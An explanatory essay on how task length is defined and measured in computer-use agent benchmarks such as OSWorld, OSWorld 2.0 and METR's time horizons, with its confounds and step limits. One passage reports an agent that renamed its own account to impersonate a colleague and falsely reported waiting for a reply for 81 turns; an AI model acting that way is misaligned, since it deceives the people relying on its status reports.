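# How task length is defined in computer-use evaluations, and what else it measures

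## What is a computer-use evaluation, and what would it mean to measure length alone?

A computer-use evaluation tests whether an AI system can get work done on an ordinary computer by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. The system, called a computer-use agent, receives a request in plain language, perhaps to duplicate two slides in a presentation or to file an expense claim. When it stops, researchers check whether the computer is in the state the request called for. They report the share of tasks the agent completed, and often that this share falls as tasks get longer. In these reports, "longer" can mean more mouse and keyboard operations, more working time for a person, more applications, or more files. It is less clear whether any of these measures length itself rather than the difficulty that tends to come with it.

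### The agent's cycle and the final check

Most current agents work in a cycle. They receive an image of the screen, decide what to do, issue a command and receive a new image. In a talk recorded in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the benchmark researcher Mengqi Yuan compared the agent to a person "closing their eyes to think, then opening them to act". *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a state, the agent sees only part of it, each command moves the computer to a new state, and a reward function assigns a score at the end. Partial observability matters for long tasks because the agent has to remember information that is no longer on the screen, such as the contents of an email it read earlier. The cycle ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step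 limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

Before each run, the test software starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) from a saved snapshot. It then downloads documents, opens programs and arranges windows as specified in a configuration file. Xie and colleagues start many tasks midway, with a file already open, because people often want help in the middle of a job. After the run, a script retrieves the relevant evidence and compares it with the expected result. For example, if the request was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data.

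OSWorld tasks are graded only on their end state. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the tasks one by one, points out that an agent is not penalised for taking an unexpected route. For example, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet by clicking through them or by running a short program. Epoch AI estimated that a text terminal alone is enough for about 15% of the tasks, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in a further 30%. The number of operations in a task therefore depends on the route, and anyone stating its length has to choose a route first.

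Measuring length also requires choosing a unit. An action is one operation on the computer, such as a click, a typed string or a scroll. A step is one turn of the cycle in which the agent observes, decides and acts, and it may contain several actions. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks in two ways. With one tool call (roughly, one action) allowed per step, the model averaged 190.5 calls in 190.5 steps. With several calls allowed per step, it averaged 481.8 calls in 103 steps. The same tasks therefore appear about two and a half times as long in the second setup if length is counted in actions, but just over half as long if it is counted in steps.

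### Two benchmarks

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, evaluators may drop eight that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361. The tasks use a web browser, an office suite, an image editor and similar programs, and 101 of them involve more than one application. The median task took human testers 111.94 seconds. The testers were computer science students who had not used the software before. They completed about 72% of the tasks, compared with 12.24% for the best model at the time.

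That gap has closed. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version from July 2025, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system built around a model, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%. Scores may have little room to rise further, because Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks it reviewed to have serious errors. Some of those errors make a task too easy to pass, though, so they do not set an exact ceiling. When agents rarely fail on a benchmark, researchers can learn little from it about why they fail.

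OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is a separate test with much longer tasks, by the same laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person an estimated 1.6 hours. It runs its own copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so their contents stay the same between runs. Scripts, with limited help from a language model, check the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Yuan and colleagues report a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and binary completion, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

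Newer models do better, but their scores are hard to compare. Steel.dev, a site that tracks published results, lists a binary completion rate of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, from a run in which Anthropic, the model's developer, modified tasks and grading. Snorkel AI's account of the talk gives the same model a rate above 45%. The highest rate Steel.dev lists without such modifications is 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

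### One expense claim, measured four ways

One OSWorld 2.0 task shows what each measure of length captures. The user attended NeurIPS 2025 and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration fee, flights and accommodation reimbursed. The receipts are in the user's inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and an open policy document explains the procedure. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent reaches the policy's account codes at step 9 and opens two accommodation receipts at around step 100. It finds the user's employee number in an old claim at step 139 and checks the bank charges at step 249. At step 274 it writes a script that produces three attachments. It has started filling in the form by step 290 and submits the claim at step 492. It earns 0.76 of the available credit, losing some for errors in the per-diem location and for images missing from the attachments.

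This run has 493 steps, and each step that the paper illustrates contains one action, so the run is several hundred actions long. The 493 is a realised step count, the number of steps an agent took in a particular run, including detours. A reference action count would exclude the detours, because it is the number of actions in a known correct solution. The task's length in human time is an estimate of how long a skilled user would need, which two annotators supplied for every task in the benchmark.

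The task is five applications long if we count every one the agent used: the word processor, the email service, the bank, the expense portal and the terminal. But the agent chose to use the terminal, and a person who assembled the attachments by hand could have managed with the other four. Files are even harder to count, because the total could include only the three attachments, or also the policy document and the materials the user had saved on the desktop.

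The same claim is also difficult in ways that have little to do with its length. One of the accommodation receipts lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and the agent has to enter the right figure. The employee number appears neither in the request nor in any email. These are examples of intrinsic difficulty, which is how much a task demands in reasoning, precision or finding hidden information, regardless of how many steps it has.

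Another factor is domain familiarity, which is how well the person or agent already knows the application and its procedures. Someone in the accounts office may know that conference airfare goes under code 10120, whereas a newcomer has to find that in the policy. The same claim therefore takes the newcomer more actions and more time. Finally, filling in the form requires grounding, which is turning an intention such as "press Save" into the right location on the screen. Small, crowded controls make grounding harder, regardless of how many of them a task requires.

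Each of these is a potential confound, a factor that varies with length and also affects success, so its effect can be mistaken for length's. An agent might duplicate two slides correctly but fail at the expense claim, which is longer but also involves more hidden information, a less familiar procedure and more controls to hit. The two scores cannot show which of these differences caused the failure.

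### Why length should matter at all

Even if nothing else changes, an agent should fail more often on longer tasks because there are more steps to get wrong. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.98, that is 82% for a task of 10 steps and 36% for a task of 50, even though no step in the longer task is harder.

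The formula also shows how quickly the required reliability rises with task length. The chance of success halves about every 34 steps at 98% reliability per step and about every 69 at 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length an agent can handle. At 98%, an agent would complete a 493-step task like the expense run about once in 21,000 attempts. To have an even chance, it would need to get about 99.86% of its steps right.

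Real agents depart from all of these assumptions. For example, they can repair mistakes. If an agent with a per-step success rate of 98% catches and fixes half of its errors, its effective rate is 99%, and its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 36% to about 61%. Yuan and colleagues found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each agent's activity, which suggests that the agents they tested did not try to fix mistakes very often.

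Steps are not independent either. An account code misread at step 9 can spoil several lines of the form hundreds of steps later. If Claude Opus 4.8 passed each of 27 checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0 independently at its average rate of 54.8%, it would pass them all less than once in ten million attempts. It actually passes every checkpoint on about one task in five. The calculation is crude because checkpoints carry different weights, but the weights can't explain such a large gap. Some tasks must be much easier than others, or checkpoints within a task must tend to pass and fail together, and probably both are true.

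Errors may not be spread evenly along a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Most of the runs involved answering questions with web and file tools. The median error occurred 18% of the way through. Early decisions may be riskier, but a constant error rate could also produce this result if errors were so frequent that the first one usually came early.

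The formula only makes sense if *n* is a length that does not depend on how well the agent did. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the one a run realises, since repeated failures can make a task that requires twenty operations take eighty. If researchers plot success against the steps agents took, some runs will be long because they went badly.

### Length itself

Measuring the effect of length alone means comparing a task with one that has more steps, each equally hard, so that *n* in the formula increases while *p* stays the same.

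Benchmarks rarely compare short and long tasks whose steps are equally hard. Suppose an agent completes 82% of 10-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks, as it would if its success rate per step were 98% on the short tasks and 95% on the long ones. Had the steps stayed equally hard, it would have completed 36% of the long tasks, so the drop from 82% to 36% could be attributed to length and the drop from 36% to 8% to harder steps. But one could also make the steps of the short tasks harder first, which lowers success from 82% to 60%, and then lengthen the tasks, which lowers it from 60% to 8%. Length then accounts for 52 percentage points of the drop instead of 46. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, there is no unique way to divide the drop between them, and experiments that change one at a time are helpful.

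Lengthening the expense claim without changing anything else would mean adding more receipts of the same kind, for the same portal, under the same codes. OSWorld 2.0 deliberately rules out such repetition, along with strings of unrelated subtasks, and requires a task's difficulty to come from interdependent parts of a workflow. That is a reasonable way to get realistic work, but it means that the benchmark's longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in more than length. The number of steps can also reveal little about a task's difficulty. An agent asked to rebuild a bracket from an engineering drawing in the design program FreeCAD took 202 steps and earned a partial score of 0.35, less than half of what the 493-step expense run earned. The two tasks have different checkpoints, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but the shorter task clearly required harder geometry.

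FreeCAD is a clear example of a confound: if the longer tasks in a benchmark happened to use harder software, success would fall with length, but length would not be the cause. Memory is different because the length of the run helps cause the difficulty. Yuan said in the talk that agents often read a number at the start of a run, have lost it by step 300, and then get an otherwise easy entry wrong. Having more to remember is a consequence of length, so subtracting it as a confound would remove part of the effect being measured.

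People can reasonably disagree about which difficulties to attribute to length. Entering an account code is easy with the policy on the screen and harder 280 steps after reading it. Under the definition above, the baseline is each step's difficulty in a short task, so the extra difficulty counts as an effect of length. Someone who instead judged each step as the agent meets it, with everything it has to remember by then, would call the later step harder and attribute to length only the accumulation of chances to fail. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, include memory in the concept, calling a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. By that standard, five hundred unrelated clicks would not make a long-horizon task.

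A task's memory load does not always rise with its number of steps. Processing twenty receipts one by one takes many steps but requires little memory, while a short task can require the agent to remember a dozen figures at once. Yuan and colleagues label 43 of their 108 tasks as requiring the agent to track many items, and that label could describe either a task's length or its difficulty. Interruptions are also hard to classify. During the expense claim, a new email changes what the agent has to do. The benchmark's designers put the email there, so it is a feature of that task, but in an office a longer job leaves more time for such messages to arrive.

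Some effects of length even help the agent. For example, by the fifth line of an expense form, it has already seen how the first four work.

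## What does counting actions measure?

Researchers describe task length with both reference action counts, set before any agent runs, and realised step counts, taken from an agent's attempt. The two can differ widely, since an agent can take a hundred steps to do something a person does in one click.

### The steps an agent took

Realised counts are easy to collect because the test software logs every step anyway. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses one when it describes its tasks as requiring an average of 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7. In the same setting, with one call per step, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5. The tasks were the same but the count was about 40% lower, so a realised count depends on the model as well as the task.

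The measured difference in length between two benchmarks also depends on which model takes them. Yuan and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 45.8 steps on MyPCBench, a test set on one user's personalised computer, while Opus 4.7 averages 318.4 on OSWorld 2.0. They argue that the gap can't come from a weaker agent wasting steps, since Opus 4.7 is the stronger model. But stronger models do not always take fewer steps. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 253.3 steps on OSWorld 2.0, fewer than Opus 4.7, so using Sonnet 4.6 for both benchmarks lowers the ratio from about 7 to 5.5, though OSWorld 2.0 still looks much longer.

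The more serious problem is that failure changes the count, as when repeated failures turn the twenty-operation task into one of eighty. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 agent actions changed anything outside the agent. Measuring length from this log would count a short errand as a failed long task. If enough runs are like this, the success–length curve (the share of tasks completed, plotted against length) slopes downwards even if length has no effect.

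Long failed runs are common. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run. For three of the agents (Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator), failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. Task length may also explain part of the gap, because the agents failed more often on tasks that took people more steps. Dividing each run's steps by the task's reference count would help separate the effect of task length from the other causes. Xue and colleagues report that ratio only for successful runs, where Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator and other agents took about as many as the annotator.

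*OSWORLD-HUMAN* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) examines repeated actions in 39 OSWorld tasks. One of the agents studied, GTA1, uses a large model to plan and a smaller one to find screen coordinates. When asked to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, the planner correctly chose to click on the list of search engines, but the smaller model kept returning coordinates near the tab bar. The agent reached its limit of 100 steps, having wasted 72 of them in ten loops. Among failed runs of more than 50 steps, the paper attributes 66% of the steps to loops caused by grounding errors. Its detection rule looks for consecutive steps with similar plans, actions, click positions or screenshots, so it may also pick up loops with other causes. Even so, a realised count for this agent partly measures how accurately it finds screen coordinates.

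Failure can also make a run short. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 200 long tasks on the live web, many of them built from people's browsing histories. GPT-5.4 scored zero on seven tasks, and on four of those it wrote a detailed, correct plan but stopped after a few steps. Claude Opus 4.6 more often kept gathering information until it ran out of steps. On the same tasks, failures would therefore cluster at the short end of the curve for GPT-5.4 and at the long end for Claude Opus 4.6.

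### How people produce a reference count

A reference count avoids these problems because it does not depend on how any agent performed. For OSWorld, two computer science graduate students on Abhyankar's team wrote out a solution to each of the 369 tasks. They started from the sources OSWorld's designers had used, such as a forum answer about changing a browser setting, and translated them into the clicks and keystrokes that OSWorld allows. Where they found no clear source, they worked out the actions themselves and compared the result with the one OSWorld expected. Each student checked the other's work. They then performed every solution in the virtual machine and confirmed that the grading script accepted it.

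The action counts depend on what the students thought a typical user would do. The students allowed keyboard shortcuts but ruled out scripts, except for operating-system tasks and tasks whose original source used one. Many of the spreadsheet tasks would have taken far fewer actions with a short script.

Most of the tasks are short. From these counts, Epoch AI puts the median at 6 actions, with about 12% of tasks above 20 and 5% above 50. A typical task, filling the background layer of an open image with green, takes 6 actions. A much rarer one, marking students' multiple-choice exams against an answer key and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104. Much of that length presumably comes from repeating the same steps for each student, so the exam task is closer than most to being long without being hard.

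Xue and colleagues also use a reference count, the number of steps a human annotator needed. They label tasks of up to 5 steps easy, 6 to 10 medium, and 11 or more hard. These labels are convenient, but they conflate length with difficulty. A twelve-click form full of obvious choices is rated harder than a four-click search that depends on finding an obscure filter.

With a reference count, researchers can also measure how directly an agent worked. Abhyankar and colleagues score each completed task as the reference count divided by the realised count, and each failed task as zero. They average these scores and then apply a penalty for steps spent on failures. The best of 16 agents completed 41.4% of tasks but scored 15.6% on this measure, or 9.6% with a stricter reference count. The paper's headline claim that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary comes from dividing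 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6. Because of the penalty, those multiples reflect both extra steps on completed tasks and steps spent on failed ones.

Open-ended tasks on the live web may have no reference count. Jang and colleagues do not know the fewest steps each of their tasks requires, so they report the score earned per step.

### Single actions and groups

The stricter count comes from a second set of solutions, in which the students grouped actions that a user could perform correctly from one view of the screen. Clicking on a text field, typing and pressing Enter are three actions but one group, because nothing that appears between them affects what to do next. The averages for single-application tasks are as follows.

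| Application | Single actions | Groups | Actions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Impress (presentations) | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Chrome (web) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| VLC (video) | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| VS Code (programming) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
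| GIMP (images) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Grouping shortens the average Thunderbird task from 6.7 single actions to 3.8 groups, but it doesn't shorten every task by the same factor. Calc tasks are more than twice as long as Chrome tasks in single actions and almost the same length in groups. Writer tasks are longer than Thunderbird tasks by one count and shorter by the other. The choice of unit can therefore change the shape of a success–length curve, not just the labels on its axis. A researcher who sorted OSWorld into short and long tasks would also classify some of them differently depending on the unit.

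The difference comes from how the applications behave. A spreadsheet stays in place while the user clicks on a cell, types a formula and fills a column, whereas a click in a browser often loads a new page. The number of groups therefore reflects how often a person has to look at the screen again, and the number of single actions reflects how much mouse and keyboard work there is. The better *n* for the formula *p*ⁿ depends on where an agent goes wrong. Its chances to fail increase with the number of groups if it mostly misreads new screens, and with the number of clicks if it mostly misses its target.

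### The same tasks through different interfaces

Evaluators also affect the count through the tools they give an agent. On OSWorld 2.0, batching took Claude Opus 4.8 from 190.5 single-action steps to 103 steps with 481.8 tool calls, and Opus 4.7 from 318.4 single-action steps to 160.7 steps with 597.1 calls. Batching roughly halved the number of steps for both models, but it multiplied the number of calls by about 2.5 for Opus 4.8 and 1.9 for Opus 4.7. The agents may have made more calls because they did not have to stop and look at the screen before each one. The share of tasks completed changed much less, from 18.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4.8 and from 13.9% to 18.2% for Opus 4.7.

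Differences between models are even larger. GPT-5.5, which always batches, averaged 149.8 calls on these tasks, a quarter as many as Opus 4.7 with batching, and earned almost the same partial score (49.5% against 48.9%). Yuan and colleagues put the share of code, programming interfaces and direct file edits at 78% for GPT-5.5 and about 37% for Opus 4.7. Such methods can lower the count because a script that changes two hundred cells is one call, the same as a click on one cell.

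Epoch AI estimates that terminal commands and scripts can replace much or all of the clicking in nearly half of the original OSWorld's tasks. For example, installing a VS Code extension from a local file takes either one terminal command or several clicks through the program's menus. Withholding a code tool does not reliably prevent this. Epoch AI saw some agents without one download programming packages anyway.

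The reference solutions mostly exclude scripts, so for many of these tasks the reference count measures the length of a method the agent may not use. This mismatch probably varies across the benchmark. Spreadsheet tasks have the highest reference counts of any single application, and Epoch AI singles them out as especially easy to script. An agent that writes code would then do unusually well on tasks that look long, and its success–length curve would be flatter than that of an agent that clicks. That difference would not mean that the agent that writes code handles long tasks better.

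The number of steps also depends on what the agent sees. Abhyankar and colleagues ran one agent, Agent S2, on one task from each application with three kinds of input. The GIMP task took 49 steps with screenshots alone, 17 when the agent also received an accessibility tree (a structured list of the controls in a window), and 12 when the screenshots also had a label on each control. In Writer, adding the tree raised the count from 21 steps to the limit of 50, and adding labels as well lowered it to 16. One task per application is too few to show which input is best, but the GIMP result shows that the same agent can take about four times as many steps on the same task when its input changes.

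### When the step limit decides the outcome

Evaluators stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, partly to control cost. On Odysseys, 100 steps take Claude Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50. If a task needs more steps than the limit allows, the agent fails however well it works, so the limit alone makes success rates fall as tasks get longer.

In the expense claim from OSWorld 2.0, the agent submitted the form at step 492, eight steps before the 500-step limit. If the evaluators had stopped the run at step 300, it would have ended soon after the agent began filling in the form. At step 150, the agent would not yet have checked the bank charges.

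Inefficient agents reach the step limit on shorter tasks. An agent that takes 2.6 steps per reference action, as Operator did on its successful runs, would use up 100 steps on a task of about 38 reference actions. The original OSWorld experiments had a tighter limit of 15 steps. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions by the students' count, so an agent following the reference route one action at a time could not have finished any of them within that limit.

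Odysseys gives the clearest example of how a step limit can make success fall more steeply with task length. Its difficulty labels depend largely on how many stages and websites a task involves. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement on 97.8% of the easy tasks and 11.0% of the hard ones, but 39% of its runs hit the limit. When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit to 200 steps, the share of all tasks that Opus completed rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, it rose from about 10% to about 65%, which means that much of the original gap between easy and hard tasks came from the limit.

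More steps do not help every agent. On the same 76 tasks, the small open model Qwen 3.5-9B completed one within 100 steps and no others by step 200. It often switched back and forth between tabs without making progress, and only 10.5% of its runs reached the higher limit, so the limit was not what prevented it from completing more tasks.

We can check for this effect by raising the step limit and seeing whether the score changes. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* explains that submissions to OSWorld 2.0 are scored at 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 scores about 14% at all three, so a shortage of steps does not explain its failures. The main results table gives 13.0% at 500 steps, but that is a difference of only about one of the 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged only 95.2 steps, which suggests that it usually stopped before reaching the limit.

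That result does not carry over to other models on the same benchmark. In the single-action setting, Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3 both averaged more than 300 steps under the 500-step limit, so some of their runs may well have ended at the limit. Counting such runs is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace raising the limit, because more steps might not help every run that reaches it. The agent that was looking for Bing also ran out of steps, and it might have spent another hundred the same way as the first. Ideally, evaluators would raise the limit and report the change in score separately for short and long tasks, because a small overall change can hide a large gain on the few longest tasks.

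### What a minimal count leaves out

Even when researchers use a reference count, settle on a unit and set a generous limit, every action counts as one, however hard it is. In one VS Code task, GTA1 tried to open a folder by clicking a blue "Open" button and failed after 100 steps because it could not find the right coordinates. In a reference solution, that click is one action. Typing a formula is also one action, whether it adds two cells or combines conditions from three sheets, and working out the formula beforehand takes no actions. GIMP tasks have the lowest average count in the table, at 2.8, yet Agent S2 took 49 steps on one of them.

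A measure of length should not go up just because a button is small, so weighting actions equally is not in itself a mistake. In the formula, a reference count is meant to measure *n*, and the difficulty of each click belongs in *p*. Comparing tasks with different counts becomes a problem when researchers assume that *p* is the same for both. In OSWorld it may well not be, since the higher counts come disproportionately from spreadsheets and from tasks that span several applications. A comparison of its long and short tasks is therefore partly a comparison of spreadsheets with image editing.

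The recorded minimum also may not be the true minimum. The two students looked for the shortest solution a person would think of and checked that it worked. This is sensible, but it isn't an exhaustive search, so a task they completed in six actions might be possible in five. For example, a user can save a file with two clicks in a menu or with one keyboard shortcut. A difference of one action is trivial for a 104-action task, but it changes the length of the median six-action task by 17%, and half of the benchmark's tasks are that length or shorter.

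Even when the minimum number of actions is correct, a task can have more than one shortest solution. For example, an agent might widen a spreadsheet column by dragging a thin border or by typing a number into a dialog box. If both methods lead to equally short solutions, the reference count is the same for each, but an agent with poor aim is much more likely to fail when it drags the border.

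## What does human completion time measure?

Human completion time includes the thinking that an action count leaves out, such as working out a formula before typing it. Researchers can also use time to compare a spreadsheet task with a programming task that involves no clicking. But different people take different amounts of time to do the same task, and they spend some of that time on things that have little to do with how much work the task contains.

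### From timed people to a time horizon

The best-known measure based on human time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI agent about eight times on each one, and fitted a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

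success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The horizon is therefore a length of human time, not the time the agent spends working, which is usually much shorter.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and *b* is 0.6, roughly the average for METR's tasks. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. The last column of the table shows a different curve, in which every minute of human time carries the same risk of failure, as each step does in the formula *p*ⁿ.

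| Human time | Odds of failure | Predicted success | Success at constant risk per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.3 | 77% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 65% | 71% |
| 60 minutes | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1.8 | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 3.3 | 23% | 6% |

The same agent would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

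The fitted curve falls more slowly than the constant-risk curve. One possible reason is that tasks with the same human time vary a lot in difficulty, so some long ones are easy for an agent. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements, reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for GPT-5, the model would succeed about half the time on most of these tasks.

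### Whose time it is

Kwa and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They were skilled but, like new contractors, had little context, meaning the knowledge of a particular project that an experienced employee would have.

Completion time can depend more on how well a person knows the codebase than on the task. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on five issues from one of METR's code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files, which took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93. For the agent with the 60-minute horizon, the formula predicts a success rate of 90% on this issue if we use the maintainer's time and 41% if we use the contractor's.

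The agents' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. On the task of adding comments, the three models that Kwa and colleagues tested failed all 30 runs. But agents and contractors struggled for different reasons. Contractors often did not know the tools and had to ask what a program called DVC was, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the amount of context in a real codebase. Contractors therefore spent some of their time learning things the agents already knew, so their times may have predicted the agents' success partly by coincidence.

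In recordings of 50 attempts, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic). On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the times of short tasks most, so a 10-minute task may contain much less than a sixth of the work in a 60-minute one.

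METR's times also depend on how failed attempts are treated. Kwa and colleagues use only successful attempts and take their geometric mean, which gives less weight to unusually slow ones than an ordinary average does. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and three others give up. The task's recorded length is 2.8 hours, and the three failures don't affect it. Dividing by the 40% success rate, to include the effort that produced no result, would give 7.1 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably makes long tasks look too short, because people often failed more than half of their attempts on them.

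Kwa and colleagues had a reason for leaving out the failures, though. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard task and starting another. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the contractors, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although the contractors were paid for up to 8 hours per task. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, and here the decline came partly from how they were paid.

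METR now says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, since professionals usually have more context for their work. Selecting only successful attempts biases the times downward, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues also looked for features other than time that make tasks hard. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as a resource the agent can use up, an environment that changes by itself, or a mistake that can't be undone. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the longer tasks, and each task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

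Agents did worse on messier tasks than the human times predicted. Each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The success rate of the agent in the table falls 15 points when a task goes from 60 minutes to 2 hours, so two extra factors would lower it about as much as that doubling in length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation between tasks that human time left unexplained.

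Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. Messiness is therefore a confound, and fitting a curve to time alone mixes some of its effect into the effect of length, though it is hard to say how much. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to trouble the models, which may exaggerate the relationship between messiness and performance.

Some of the factors also depend on task length. For example, a task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a relatively weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. A longer task gives that person more opportunities to make one, even if each step is equally safe, so adjusting for this factor raises the same problem as adjusting for memory.

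### Where computer-use times come from

None of the tasks in that study required a mouse, so the time horizon was not designed around computer use. Researchers who want to put computer-use tasks on the same scale have to rely on the less consistent human times that their benchmarks provide.

For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues timed students on their first attempts, with software that was new to them. The median of about 112 seconds therefore includes the time a newcomer spends looking through menus, although METR calls these times "demo lengths", which might suggest a practised demonstration. The students also tried 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They were faster there, with a median of 35.38 seconds, and completed 88% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% on OSWorld.

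In *OSWORLD 2.0*, two annotators each estimated a skilled user's time on every task by choosing a range, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours". Yuan and colleagues converted each range to its midpoint and took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other chose two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes and the recorded time would be about 137 minutes.

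These numbers are less precise than they look. Tasks that take 2 hours and 5 hours can fall in the same range and receive the same value, and many tasks in the benchmark share identical times. Random errors in the times would also tend to flatten a success–length curve, because some long tasks would be counted as short and vice versa.

Estimates can also be systematically too low. Kwa and colleagues checked annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Four issues rated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two rated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. The annotators had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, so the contractors' lack of context probably explains much of the discrepancy. The check covered only six issues, but it suggests that estimates for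 someone familiar with the code can be far too low for a newcomer, especially on easy tasks.

Yuan and colleagues describe the median task in OSWorld 2.0 as about 48 times longer than in the original OSWorld, but this ratio compares an estimated time for skilled users on the new tasks with a measured time for newcomers on the old ones. The ratio would probably have been larger if newcomers had attempted the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

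### METR's 2025 estimate for computer use

In July 2025, METR extended its method to other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which used published scores from nine benchmarks instead of new experiments. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter. These estimates are now out of date, because leading agents' scores on the corrected version of OSWorld have risen above 80%. The method still shows what it takes to convert a computer-use score into a task length.

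METR first divided every human time in OSWorld by the students' overall success rate of 72.36%, which raised the median from 112 to 155 seconds. The result would be the expected total time if a person retried a task until it worked, with the same chance of success each time. But METR had only one success rate for the whole benchmark, so a task that every student completed received the same correction as one that most of them failed. The adjustment makes every task 38% longer, so it cannot change which ones are longest.

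The slope was a larger problem because METR had only each agent's overall OSWorld score, not results for individual tasks, and a single score can't determine both *h* and *b*. METR therefore assumed that *b* was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

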